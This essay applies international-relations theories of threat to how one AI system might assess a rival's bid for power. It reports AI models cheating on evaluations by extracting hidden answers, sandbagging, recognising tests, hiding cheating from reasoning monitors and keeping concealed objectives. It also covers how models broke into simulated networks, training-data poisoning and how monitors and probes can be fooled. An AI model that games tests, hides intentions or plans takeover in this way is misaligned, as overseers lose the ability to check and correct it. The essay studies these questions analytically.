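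A more serious limitation is that the count measures compute by building, while judging a rival requires an estimate of the compute that rival uses. Three companies use Colossus 2, and overhead images don't show how they divide it or how much of Anthropic's share runs any one model. Epoch AI also estimated in March 2026 that its dataset held only 26% of the world's AI compute, because it concentrates on the largest sites. A rival spread over hundreds of small sites could be much stronger than its best-known building suggests.

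### Testing the rival directly

A judging system can also test a rival directly, which a government can't do with an enemy's army. Anyone with access to a public model can give it problems and count how many it solves. This tests what the rival's resources can achieve, including the effect of algorithmic knowledge that satellite images don't show. But the result can depend heavily on the tester's choices, even if the rival doesn't underperform on purpose.

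In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
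| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR regarded none of these as a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the usual method puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Counting cheating as success makes Sol's estimate more than twenty times higher, which changes the ranking. METR instead relied on the general trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models.

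METR's usual method makes sense for measuring honest work, but a system judging a threat has reason to consider cheating too, because a rival making a bid for power would not follow the rules and finding a flaw in a test takes skill. Still, the highest figure may overstate the rival's ability, since a model that steals the answer to a long task might fail the task if there were no answer to steal.

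GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, presents a different difficulty because its score on ARC-AGI-3 depended on the software used to test it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. Software called a harness passes the game to the model and controls how much the model can remember between moves. Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. It scored 99.9%, at a lower cost, with a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning and condensed long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* treats both scores as valid for different purposes. The standard harness is for comparing models under equal conditions, and the other is for measuring what a model can do with the features its developer built for it.

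A judging system would mostly need the second figure, because a rival will use the best set-up it has, but an outsider may not know what that is. Even OpenAI was puzzled when Sol did badly at these games, and its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the problem to the harness. Changing two settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Mixing results from different harnesses also distorts comparisons between rivals. Many outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with a score of 7.8% for Sol, but The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Sol's score came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, which is still a large gap.

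Changes in a score are also hard to interpret. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An AI system that looked only at how many times a rival's horizon had multiplied could mistake a small advance for a large one.

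Newer work has not settled the matter. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One task required models to design new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks overstate what AI can do, because data from OpenAI and Google indicate much shorter time horizons on real research work. If he is right, an AI system that judged rivals by their test scores would overestimate the strength of some of them.

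### What is easier to see than a state's power, and what is harder

Hardware is probably easier to count than an army. No one can hide the cooling equipment of a data centre that draws as much power as a city, and most AI chips can be converted to a common unit, unlike tanks and infantry. The owner's money may be fairly visible too. Anthropic recently sold shares to the public, and listed companies have to publish accounts. Money that a system controls itself is harder to see, since it could sit in accounts under other people's names. Copies are harder to count than soldiers because they need no barracks and their number can change within a day.

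Algorithmic knowledge is harder to see than most of a state's resources because developers guard it from one another. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Seeing that evidence would still have left other developers in doubt, because researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of it. Counting chips would not have revealed the acceleration either, since METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

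A judging system also can't test a model it can't access. Anthropic's most capable models in METR's study were unreleased, and the forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the acceleration appears only when those models are included. Cotra has proposed requiring companies to sell any model they use internally. She wants to stop one company from gaining unaccountable power, but the rule would also let other AI systems test a rival before it had pulled far ahead.

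Backers may be the hardest part of aggregate power to assess. An army has a budget and a chain of command, but a person who helps an AI system may have no formal tie to it and may not know that the instructions come from an AI. The owner who lends the rival 90 of its 100 units of compute might not decide whether to cut it off until the bid for power had begun.

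## Proximity and offensive capability

To threaten the judging system, a rival that keeps all its compute during a power bid must still be able to reach what that system cares about and take or disable it. Walt listed proximity and offensive capability as separate sources of threat, but they are harder to separate for AI systems than for states.

### Why distance weakens states

The economist Kenneth Boulding argued in *Conflict and Defense* (1962) that an armed force grows weaker the farther it travels from its base. He called the rate of decline the loss-of-strength gradient.

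Suppose a country has an army worth 100 units at home, which loses 5 units for every 100 km it advances, and its neighbour has an army worth 60 units at home. If the neighbour's capital is 1,000 km away, the larger army arrives with 50 units and is weaker than the defender. If the capital is 600 km away, the army arrives with 70 units and is stronger. A forward base has a similar effect to a shorter distance, since 90 units kept at a base 200 km from the capital would arrive as 80. Boulding reasoned this way about the Cold War. According to Military Strategy Magazine, he thought it made more sense for the United States to station forces in Europe than to add to its total stock of weapons, especially nuclear missiles.

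By 1965 Boulding himself doubted that distance would continue to matter as much, because there had been "an enormous increase in the range of the deadly projectile" (quoted in Military Wiki). But missiles cannot occupy a city, and governments still seem to worry most about the nearest armies. Defense Priorities notes that NATO's eastern members tend to fear Russia more than its western members do.

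### Access in place of distance

A message crosses the Atlantic in less than a tenth of a second, so kilometres matter little between AI systems. The closest equivalent to distance is access, meaning how few barriers stand between the rival and the things the judging system cares about. (This is a reconstruction too, like the threat formula.)

Two AI systems in the same cluster may share storage and scheduling software, and a rival that took over the scheduler could cut off the other's access to chips. Shared credentials bring systems closer. If a company gives its billing agent and its support agent the same database password, either can delete the other's records without breaking into anything. A rival may be closest when it helps train or evaluate the judging system. Developers already use AI systems to write training examples and grade answers for newer models. A rival in that position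 could change what the judging system's next version values, or give it such low marks that the developer withdraws it.

Two coding assistants from competing firms may have no access to each other's machines and still compete for the same deployment, where each customer who picks one is lost to the other. This competition gives the rival a motive, as a border dispute does between neighbours, so it affects b in the formula, whereas shared machines and passwords mostly affect s.

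Unlike geographic distance, access between AI systems can also be one-way. A system that grades another's answers can harm it, while the graded system may not know which model the grader is. Two systems could therefore rate each other's proximity very differently and both be right.

Although the internet connects almost everything, some AI systems are nearer to a target than others, because being connected to a system doesn't bring permission to use all of it. Most people who can open a bank's website can't edit its ledger. An accident at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, illustrates the difference. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported how three OpenAI models had fared against a simulated company network. A misconfigured router let the models pass off their connections as coming from inside the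 network. They could then reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), though they still had no login. The mistake moved the models closer to the target without changing the models themselves.

Security staff spend much of their time adding distance of this kind. After the test, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's adviser on computer security, repeated its advice to remove internet access from systems that don't need it and to take old systems offline if nobody can patch or monitor them (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to tighten isolation and network controls after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July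 2026.

The objection is partly right, though, because isolation keeps out only a rival that lacks the skill to get past it. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to take over AISI's network, while two newer models succeeded in every completed run. The newer models were in effect closer to the same network than Sol was. Information can also leak into an isolated environment. AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and took precautions to hide where the agent was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

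In Boulding's gradient, the effect of distance depends partly on a state's capability, since a rich state with transport aircraft and foreign bases loses less strength over distance than a poor one. This dependence is stronger for AI systems, perhaps strong enough that scoring proximity and offensive capability separately would be a mistake.

Access can also change in a moment, which borders rarely do. In the threat formula, b × s × (q − v), suppose b is 10% and q − v is 0.8. If the rival holds a password to the judging system's storage, its chance of success, s, might be 40%, and the threat is 0.032. If an administrator cancels the password and s drops to 2%, the threat is 0.0016, one-twentieth as large, although the rival is as strong and as hostile as before. The judging system can therefore ask its operators to cut off the rival's access, whereas Poland can't have a neighbour moved away.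 But a careless administrator can restore that access just as quickly, and a rival planning a bid has reason to wait for that.

### Large but harmless, small but dangerous

An AI system's offensive capability is its ability to take or disable what others hold. A weather-forecasting system might occupy 50,000 chips and threaten nobody, because it can only turn measurements into maps. A small agent on one server could be much more dangerous if it had an administrator's key to the software that every copy of the judging system runs on. The forecaster's chips still matter because whoever controls them could use them to run a different model, but that would take time and the owner would probably notice.

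An attack can also be cheap. In AISI's test, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168. Such skills also soon spread beyond the owners of the largest data centres. AISI found that on cyber tasks, two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

An AI system could attack another by persuading people as well as by breaking into computers. Most AI systems depend on an owner who can switch them off, so a rival could disable the judging system by convincing its owner that it is faulty. The nearest parallel among states is persuading an enemy's allies to desert.

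Tampering with training has no close parallel in Walt. A state can destroy an enemy's army but can seldom change the enemy's goals. A rival that can slip material into a model's training data may be able to change the goals of the model's next version. AISI, working with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, reported in 2025 that such attacks may be easier than researchers had believed. Tampering could also affect how a system judges the rival, because a system trained to trust the rival would no longer rate it as a threat.

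### Jervis's two questions

Tirpitz's fleet is an example of the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer can make others less safe, and they respond in kind. In "Cooperation under the Security Dilemma" (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the dilemma's severity depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether other states can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones.

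| | Attackers have the advantage | Defenders have the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Others cannot tell attack from defence** | Most dangerous: even peaceful states may arm to attack | States alarm one another, but each can become safer without endangering the rest |
| **Others can tell them apart** | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, but aggression may still pay | Safest: an attack is hard and the preparations give it away |

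Van Evera (1998) argues in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* that war is far more likely when conquest is easy. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* complicates this with a model of two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do worst when attackers have a moderate advantage, because deterrence then requires heavy spending and any war is large. When attackers have a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be short and do little damage. That would be little comfort to the losers of a power bid, who by definition cannot reverse it.

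Cyber skills do badly on Jervis's test because attack and defence are hard to tell apart. Finding a flaw in a program is the same work whether the finder means to exploit it or repair it. In AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, the institute's engineers had models search its own cloud systems for weaknesses, much as an intruder would. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, calls many cyber capabilities "inherently dual-use". So a judging system can infer almost nothing about a rival's intentions from the rival's skill at finding flaws.

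An AI system would learn more from the rival's conduct. Once a flaw is repaired, nobody can use it against an up-to-date system, so a rival that reports the flaws it finds is giving up weapons it could have collected by keeping them secret. But outsiders would see only the reported flaws, so they couldn't tell if the rival had reported ninety and kept ten.

### How the balance changes with scale

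Whether attackers have the advantage may depend on how much effort both sides make. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) gives the example of a country building a wall along its border. A wall along half the border is nearly useless because attackers can go around it, so extending it to cover the whole border much more than doubles its value. France's Maginot Line stopped short of the Belgian border, partly because of cost, and the Germans exploited the gap in 1940.

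Their model of cyber attacks works in a similar way. A system contains N flaws. An attacker finds A of them and a defender finds D, each at random and independently of the other. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed:

usable flaws = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

With 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the attacker's expected number of usable flaws rises and then falls.

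| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

More effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Better AI tools have the same effect as more effort, so they could follow the same pattern. In the model, a defender that finds every vulnerability is safe even from a much larger rival, so a weak system may have better prospects in cyber defence than a weak state with a strong army on its border has in Walt's account.

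But the table counts flaws, and sometimes an attacker needs only one. If each side finds 99 of the 100, the defender has missed a single flaw, and there is a 99% chance that the attacker has found it. When one flaw is enough for an attack, the defender gets almost no benefit until its search is complete. Many real attacks need several flaws, which helps the defender. The model also leaves out new flaws, which programmers add all the time. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that defenders would win decisively only if they could find a large majority of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appeared.

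They also find that defenders benefit when both sides tend to discover the same flaws. A rival built on the same model as the judging system will probably find many of the same flaws, so it may be less dangerous as a hacker than an equally skilled rival built on a different model. The two would also miss some of the same flaws, which a third system could exploit against both.

### What AISI has measured

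AISI's tests measure how quickly AI models are getting better at attacking networks, but they cannot show whether attackers or defenders are ahead, because nobody defends the networks during the tests.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks called cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack that runs from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network, can use up to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) and isn't penalized for setting off alarms. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (AISI, April 2026) reported the first completions. Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished 3 of its 10 runs and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

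| Reported | Model | Range | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
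| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

With only ten runs, three successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and six with 26% to 88%, so luck could explain part of the improvement between the two versions of Mythos. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) first reported 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. Still, the newer Mythos also completed Cooling Tower, which the earlier version had never done. Both versions had the same name, so outsiders could not tell from the name that the model had changed.

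AISI also estimates time horizons like METR's, but for cyber tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that these horizons were doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that by February 2026 the estimated doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI could not tell whether they marked a new trend, partly because its test suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more and Mythos solved all six every time.

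Zero Energy was meant to be much harder. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, and left no deliberate way in. The network has separate company, management and research sections, with automated protection on its machines. To complete the simulation, a model had to recover the stored form of an administrator's password in the research section. The run counts in the table come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and leave out one GPT-6 Astra run that an unrelated fault cut short. The median run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took just over five hours, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

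AISI obtained these results with the models' safeguards and one of Windows' main password protections switched off, on machines that lacked recent security updates. No human or AI defender responded to the intrusions. Peter Haigh of the NCSC cautioned that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, but he added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

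A single pass-or-fail range can also exaggerate a jump in capability. On Zero Energy, the success rate rose from zero for Sol to 100% for Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation the security firm carried out with OpenAI, used 226 challenges and found a smaller but still large rise, from 34 solved by Sol (15%) to 86 by Astra (38%). A judging system that saw only the Zero Energy result might conclude that a harmless rival had become unstoppable from one model to the next.

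### When a rival fails on purpose

A model can deliberately fail a test it could have passed, which researchers call sandbagging. A test result is therefore a lower bound on the model's ability, because a model that breaks into a network must be able to do so, but one that fails may have been unable or unwilling.

Suppose a judging system thinks a rival is equally likely to be a strong hacker or a weak one. Weak hackers always fail a certain test, and strong ones pass unless they are hiding their ability, which 40% of them do. A rival that passes must be strong, but one that fails still has a 29% chance of being strong (0.2 out of 0.7). Repeating the test won't help if a rival that hides its ability does so every time.

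A rival planning a power bid would have good reason to look weak until it was ready. Tirpitz, by contrast, wanted his fleet to be seen, because a fleet can deter only an enemy who knows about it. To hide its abilities by failing on purpose only when tested, a form of sandbagging, the rival has to recognise when it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In 2025 AISI compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging in an auditing game, in which one team prepares models that hide their abilities and another tries to identify them.

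AISI described the Zero Energy results as a floor because better supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance might have improved them. It was not claiming that the models had deliberately underperformed. Token caps also make results understate what models can do. AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task when it estimates trends, and without the cap the models succeed so often that it cannot calculate a time horizon.

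A score is a lower bound on capability only if the test is sound. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, the same problem that METR had with Sol. The router mistake in Zero Energy also made the models' task easier. Their success shows that they could take over that network from that starting position, but it is weaker evidence of what a rival starting outside the network could do.

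### What an AI could observe better than a state

A judging system could probably measure a rival's hacking skill better than a government can measure an enemy's army, because it can test the rival directly and repeatedly. At the median cost per run, AISI's twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would have cost about $2,000 in total, not counting the five months it took to build the network.

The judging system might not have the access to the rival that AISI had, however, because AISI tested the models with their safeguards off. A judging system that tested the public version would often get refusals, from which it would learn about the safeguards but little about the model's underlying skill.

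Proximity is easier for states to judge because both sides can look at the same map. An AI system would need to know which accounts, keys and network routes a rival can use, and even the rival's own operators may not know. AISI's staff designed Zero Energy, and the NCSC helped review its security, but the models still started closer to the target than anyone had intended.

Persuasion and tampering are probably the hardest to observe. An engineer persuaded by a rival looks like one who changed her mind on her own. Material a rival plants in training data may have no visible effect until a developer trains the next model on it, and that model may be the system judging the rival.

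## Perceived intentions: reading another system's goals

In the threat formula, a rival's intentions determine b, the chance that it will bid for power, and v, what the judging system can expect if the rival wins. The value of v depends on how closely the two systems' goals match, so the judging system has to find out what the rival wants. An outsider can measure the traces left by a rival's chips and hacking skill, but its intentions may leave no trace until it acts on them.

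### Why governments misread one another

The political scientist Sebastian Rosato (2014) argues in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* that great powers can never be confident that they know one another's intentions. He explains his reasons for policymakers in International Security's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*. Only a handful of people know whether a government plans to use force against a major rival, and they can lie. A state's statements reveal little about its intentions, because an aggressor wants to look peaceful until it is ready and a peaceful state may want to look fierce to deter an attack.

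Rosato also thinks behaviour is a poor guide to intentions. States seldom disarm enough to prove that they are harmless, because disarming would leave them vulnerable. Past behaviour helps only if the same leader still has the same goals in the same circumstances. Even historians with access to the archives disagree about whether Imperial Germany wanted security or domination of Europe. And a government that learned another's current plans still could not know next year's, since leaders lose office, change their minds or see new opportunities when technology changes.

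Rosato concludes that if China's rise continues, it and the United States will compete intensely whatever they tell each other. Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) replied to him in the same journal, in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?*. Rosato is persuasive that states can't be certain of each other's intentions, but Walt's theory requires only that some states look more dangerous than others. Britain can't be sure what France will want in twenty years, and France has nuclear weapons that could reach London, yet no British government prepares for a French attack. The term b is a probability, and a judging system can improve its estimate of b without ever being certain.

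### Signals, indices and the price of a lie

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), Robert Jervis gave scholars a way to sort evidence about intentions. As Snyder explains in *Robert Jervis*, Jervis distinguished signals, which an actor can easily send whether or not they are true, from indices, which require too much of the actor, or are too much a part of it, to be faked. For example, a promise not to invade is a signal, while a lack of ships that could carry an army is an index.

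An index stops being reliable once the other side learns that observers depend on it and finds a way to manipulate it. In 1944 the Allies set out dummy landing craft in south-east England so that Germany would expect the invasion at Calais. The same problem arises with every method of inspecting an AI system.

A signal can carry information if sending it harms the sender, but it has to harm liars more. Suppose that being trusted is worth 10 units to any state, and that admitting weapons inspectors does 4 units of harm to a peaceful state and 15 to a state with a secret weapons programme. The peaceful state admits them for a net gain of 6, while the other refuses because it would lose 5 overall. If admitting inspectors did 4 units of harm to both states, both would do it and observers would learn nothing.

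Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways a leader can make a signal costly. She can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which costs money whatever happens next, or she can tie her hands by making a public commitment that voters will punish her for breaking. In his model, leaders who use either method never bluff, and they do better on average by tying their hands, although this raises the risk of war. Fearon found it puzzling that real leaders sometimes bluff, given how plausible the reasoning against it seems.

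### What leaders and intelligence services look at

Costly signals work only if the people receiving them notice the cost and draw the expected conclusion. To find out whether they do, the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports for "In the Eye of the Beholder" (2013). She looked at what British officials cited as evidence of Nazi Germany's intentions, and what American officials cited as evidence of Soviet intentions during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term.

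Political leaders trusted their own impressions. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, wrote after meeting Hitler in September 1938 that Hitler seemed "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". Some of Chamberlain's ministers thought Hitler's broken promises were better evidence. Leaders also disagreed about acts that should have made his intentions clear. When German troops entered the Rhineland in 1936, the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, concluded that Hitler had little respect for treaties. Chamberlain went on believing that Hitler's aims were limited, even after Germany annexed Austria two years later.

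Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the Foreign Office, had concluded by mid-1934 that Hitler meant to overturn the settlement in Eastern Europe. He relied partly on what the Nazis wrote, broadcast and taught. These public statements were cheap talk in Fearon's terms, as were the private assurances that Chamberlain believed. The public statements proved more reliable, perhaps because Hitler needed his own followers to believe them.

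Intelligence services judged intentions by counting weapons. The British Chiefs of Staff inferred Germany's plans from its rearmament and estimated in April 1938 that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. American intelligence treated Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions as tactics until the middle of 1989. Reagan had changed his view of Soviet intentions a year earlier, largely through meeting Gorbachev. Some of the American reasoning was circular, because analysts used assumptions about Soviet aims to estimate future Soviet forces, then used those estimates as evidence of Soviet aims.

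Yarhi-Milo's cases make it hard to believe that governments weigh evidence as Fearon's model requires, though all of them involve democracies judging dictatorships, and she doesn't ask whose judgement was right. Third parties can distort these judgements further. Early in the Cold War, a French official at the World Bank remarked that the Communist danger was bringing Europe a great deal of American help, and that Europeans had to keep up the scare (quoted in the notes to Walt's *Testing theories of alliance formation*). One AI system's warning about another could be self-serving in the same way.

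Walt remarks that events ended the confusion about Hitler. Yarhi-Milo's documents support this and show that the decisive event was the occupation of Prague in March 1939. Germany had seized a non-German population for the first time, and Hitler had broken his word to Chamberlain personally. Within days Chamberlain told the Cabinet that no assurance from the Nazi leaders was worth anything. Britain still had time to fight and eventually win, but a system judging a rival may not, because a successful bid for power is by definition irreversible. The system would need to learn the rival's intentions beforehand, and some of the ways it might do so have no equivalent in diplomacy.

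### Reading the published specification

Several developers publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Any system that can read web pages can read them, and they are more informative than a party manifesto because developers also use them in training.

A specification describes what the developer wants. The judging system has to consider that the rival's training may have failed, in which case the specification doesn't describe the actual model. Publishing the specification constrains the developer a little, since customers and regulators can compare the model's conduct with the text. That constraint doesn't apply to a version the company builds privately for a defence ministry, or to one that a thief has altered.

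Even a sincere specification leaves much undecided. In "Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models" (2025), Jifan Zhang and colleagues wrote more than 300,000 requests that force a model to choose between two legitimate values, and gave them to twelve leading models. The models disagreed substantially on over 70,000 of the requests. A judging system that knew only the specification's text could not have predicted many of those choices, so it would do better to watch the rival make them.

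### Running the rival in simulated situations

An AI system could ask a rival AI thousands of times how it would respond to a blockade, changing one detail at a time. A general staff with the same question about an enemy commander has to ask one of its own officers to play the part.

If a rival takes none of 3,000 simulated chances to seize control, the judging system can be 95% confident that the rival would take at most about 0.1% of such chances. This upper limit comes from a standard statistical rule, which divides 3 by the number of trials. It applies only to situations like the simulated ones and assumes that the rival behaves the same way in tests as outside them.

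An AI system could run crude tests of a rival's goals through ordinary paid access. But the rival's developer would see the requests and might block them, and filters could intercept the answers. With the rival's weights, the judging system could run the tests privately, without filters, and restart the rival from any point in a conversation.

The main obstacle to reading a rival's goals is evaluation awareness, the ability to recognize a test, which could help the rival hide its goals as well as its abilities. In "Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated", Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models whether transcripts came from tests or real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for human judges.

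In the same year Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deception, worked with OpenAI to train models not to act covertly, meaning not to withhold or distort information that matters to the task. "Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training" reports that the training cut covert actions from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 model and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the models' reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this belief itself reduced covert actions. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the models believing they were being tested.

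Later models made the difficulty worse. In about 13% of transcripts from one automated audit, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be being tested. When Apollo tested early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026, the model mentioned this possibility so often that Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

If a rival recognises 90% of the simulations and behaves well in all of those, only 300 of the 3,000 trials provide evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, and the upper limit rises from 0.1% to 1%. The situation that matters most is probably also the hardest to simulate convincingly, because a model with any knowledge of the world has reason to doubt that a stranger has just given it control of a power grid.

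That doubt can also restrain the rival. In the variant of Saklakov's model where failure means shutdown, even a costless takeover needed about a 51% chance of success to be worth trying. A rival that thinks there is a 50% chance of a trap can't expect to succeed more than half the time, so it shouldn't try, even if the opportunity is real. Realistic tests may therefore lower b without revealing what the rival wants.

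Access to the weights offers a partial remedy because it allows experiments that can't be run through a chat window. Anthropic's researchers found patterns inside Sonnet 4.5 that corresponded to suspicion of being tested. When they suppressed these patterns, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common, though the model still behaved better than earlier ones in many respects.

### Examining the rival's activations

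Each layer of a language model produces long lists of numbers called activations as the model runs. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to find the pattern in those numbers that goes with a behaviour such as lying. Using a probe requires the model's weights and a machine to run them on, or a developer willing to do the work. The closest equivalent for a government would be reading an opponent's brain during negotiations.

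Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo tested such probes in "Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes" (2025). On the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B, the probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers at a threshold that also flagged 1% of ordinary conversation. But deception may be rare. If one answer in a hundred is deceptive and the probe catches 95% of those, about half of its alarms will be false.

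An experiment at Anthropic compares what auditors can find with and without inside access. For "Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives" (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from flawed scoring systems and to hide that goal. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. The training data helped the successful teams a great deal, so the weights alone might not have been enough.

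Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, is still incomplete. A probe detects patterns that resemble the examples it was trained on, so it may miss a new kind of plan. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) proved in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" that, for some kinds of network, a trainer can hide a trigger that no inspector could find in a feasible time, even with the complete weights. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions and doesn't cover today's language models, but it rules out any general guarantee that full access to a network reveals everything.

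A rival may also have no plan to detect yet. Yarhi-Milo classifies some states as opportunistic, meaning that they would take more power if they could get it with little risk or effort, but aren't working towards it. An AI system like this would usually have no plan for gaining power in its activations. The judging system would have to show it an opportunity while watching its activations, which again raises the problem of making the opportunity believable.

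### Reading the rival's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. A judging system that could read this text would sometimes find a rival's plan stated plainly. But developers usually withhold the full text from customers, and OpenAI hides GPT-6 Astra's reasoning. Without the developer's permission, the judging system could read raw reasoning only from a model whose weights it could run.

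A model's written reasoning is better evidence of its intentions when the model needs it to solve the problem. In Jervis's terms it is then an index, because a model that didn't write down its plan would carry it out less well. In "Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior", Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) had a weaker model read the reasoning of a stronger one that was cheating on programming tasks. The weaker model caught far more cheating than a monitor that saw only the actions. But when the researchers penalised the stronger model for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing about it, so its reasoning became a signal that was easy to fake rather than an index.

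Models also leave things out of their written reasoning without being trained to. For "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added answer hints to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. This is less worrying than it sounds, since using a hint takes almost no reasoning and a bid for power would take a lot. But these models are now old, and a more capable rival might do more of its planning without writing it down, or might tailor what it writes to whoever it thinks is reading.

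The second possibility would put the judging system in Chamberlain's position. Language models respond to the text they read, and the rival writes its own reasoning, so a capable rival might use that reasoning to reassure the judging system or even to give it hidden instructions. The rival would find it harder to influence the judging system through a probe that returns a single number.

### Conditioning on source code

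The methods described so far are all ways to discover what the rival wants. Program equilibrium, an idea from game theory, may let two systems cooperate without knowing each other's goals. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced it in a 2004 paper of that name, and the prisoner's dilemma shows how it works. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1.

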